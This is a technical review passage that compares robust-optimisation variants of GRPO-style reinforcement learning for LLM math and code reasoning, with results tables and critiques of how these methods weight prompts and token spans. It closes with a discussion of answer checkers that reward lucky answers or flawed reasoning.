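- **Rollout-GDRO** leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model writes for each prompt, from about 2 to 12, while keeping the average at 4.

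Rollout-GDRO samples more answers for prompts with noisier gradients, where extra answers help most. Panaganti and colleagues prove that the best number of answers for a prompt is proportional to the square root of its gradient's variance. If half the prompts have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9, the best split is two answers for each low-variance prompt and six for each high-variance one. This gives a fifth less noise than using four answers for every prompt.

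Qwen3 base models were trained on about 14,100 mathematical problems. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers across the paper's six benchmark columns, then the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 25.8 / 50.7 | 29.7 / 55.7 | 30.0 / 56.1 |
| 4B | 38.0 / 56.3 | 43.6 / 63.7 | 43.5 / 62.3 |
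| 8B | 43.6 / 62.0 | 46.9 / 67.6 | 46.1 / 67.8 |

The gains are 2.5 to 7.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 13.13% is the relative gain from 56.3 to 63.7. As with DisCO, each result comes from the run's best checkpoint.

These gains probably do not come from protecting the hardest prompts. The paper numbers its bins so that bin 0 holds the prompts the model almost never solves. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to the higher, easier bins. By step 300 with the 4-billion-parameter model, Rollout-GDRO was allocating more than 80% of all answers to prompts in bins 5 and above, though these made up less than 20% of the data. Panaganti and colleagues call these bins hard in some passages and "more solvable" in others, and their definition supports the second description.

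A true worst-group rule would favour bin 0, but this would achieve little because a prompt with only wrong answers gives GRPO no training signal. Moving effort to prompts that the model sometimes solves is a sensible curriculum, but it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

The loss used to set the weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt, so the resulting advantages average zero. The main part of the loss is therefore zero before the update, whether the model always fails a prompt, always solves it or solves it half the time. Only a small KL term and changes during the update distinguish the bins. Prompt-GDRO also divides each bin's loss by the bin's share of the data, so its weights may reflect a bin's rarity as much as its difficulty.

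The best evidence of robustness comes from a small separate test on the MATH benchmark, where the worst group's accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

### Robust weights inside an answer

A single wrong step can make a long solution fail, which is a reason to reweight parts of answers. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, by Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, applies such reweighting to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards every token. The token rewards come from a DPO model, and a learned reward model scores the whole answer. The test problems have checkable answers, but training does not use a checker.

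The method splits each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, where a solution often takes a new direction. The loss of a span is the average loss of its tokens. An adversary then reweights all the spans in a batch of 256 answers, within a KL radius of 0.01 or a chi-squared radius of 0.1. For the KL version, the software solves for the temperature that fits the radius in every batch. The chi-squared version adds $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, standard deviations of the span losses to their mean.

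These radii are so small that, if the losses are normally distributed, the KL adversary gives a span one standard deviation above the mean only about 15% more weight than an average span. Before the update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, so the spans with the highest losses are those that turned out worse than expected. The robust weights therefore shift training from reinforcing good spans towards suppressing bad ones.

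The math models started from Llama 3 8B and the coding models from Qwen3 8B. The baseline used the same token-level training without the adversary.

| Test | Baseline | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
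| MBPP (code) | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

Among the mathematical tests, the largest gain is on GSM8K in English, which is closest to the training data, and the gain in Spanish is about one point. If the method protected against distribution shift, we would expect larger gains on unfamiliar tests. On MBPP, the robust versions mostly recover what the baseline had lost relative to supervised fine-tuning alone, which scores 69.4.

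The mathematical runs also differed in more than their loss. The baseline had an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, against 0.005 for the robust versions, and collected half as many answers per round. Each result comes from a single run. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, the baseline scored 80.2 and the robust versions 79.8 and 80.1.

The spans seem to matter for the chi-squared version. Treating each answer as a single span lowered its MATH-500 score from 22.4 to 18.6, a drop of about twice the standard error of a score on 500 problems. The KL version's score changed by only 0.2. Adding the span weights to PPO, which lacks the token rewards, gave 14.2 and 15.8 on MATH-500, below plain PPO's 17.0. The method takes only 16% to 17% longer than the baseline.

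### What checking the answer leaves out

When a program checks the answers, a high-scoring answer marked wrong is nearly always a real mistake, so a low temperature does much less harm than it does with DFT's unchecked negatives. However, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, exact matching can reject a correct solution because of how the model formatted the answer, so developers often add symbolic simplification and rewards for the right format. A robust loss would concentrate on these false negatives when the model is confident in them.

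Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is harder to handle. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a multiple-choice physics question about magnets. The model mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south, concluded that they attract, and still chose the correct option. A checker that checks only the final choice rewards the whole solution. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on such rewards. The model's success rate on AIME problems was much lower when a solution counted only if its reasoning was also sound, and that stricter rate levelled off as the number of attempts approached 64.

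Lucky answers make up a larger share of right answers on hard questions. Suppose that whenever a model fails to solve a problem properly, it still has a 5% chance of landing on the right answer. Then about 1% of its right answers are lucky on a problem it properly solves 80% of the time, compared with 71% on a problem it properly solves 2% of the time. Giving hard questions more weight therefore gives lucky answers more weight. When one answer in eight is right, DisCO pushes that answer up with a total weight of 1, compared with 0.33 for GRPO. DisCO's adversary doesn't correct for this, because it reweights only the wrong answers.

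*FAPO* (2025) finds that lucky answers speed up learning early on, when the model can't yet produce sound solutions, but may hold it back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. Its method therefore lets the model learn from flawed solutions at first and gradually shifts towards sound ones.

Any such correction needs a way to judge the reasoning. For formal proofs, a proof checker verifies every step. For ordinary text, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has a second model predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning, which tests whether the reasoning leads to that answer. *ContextRL* has a reviewer give flawed solutions a negative score even when the final answer is right. But a reviewing model makes mistakes, so using one brings back some of the label noise that checking the answer had removed.
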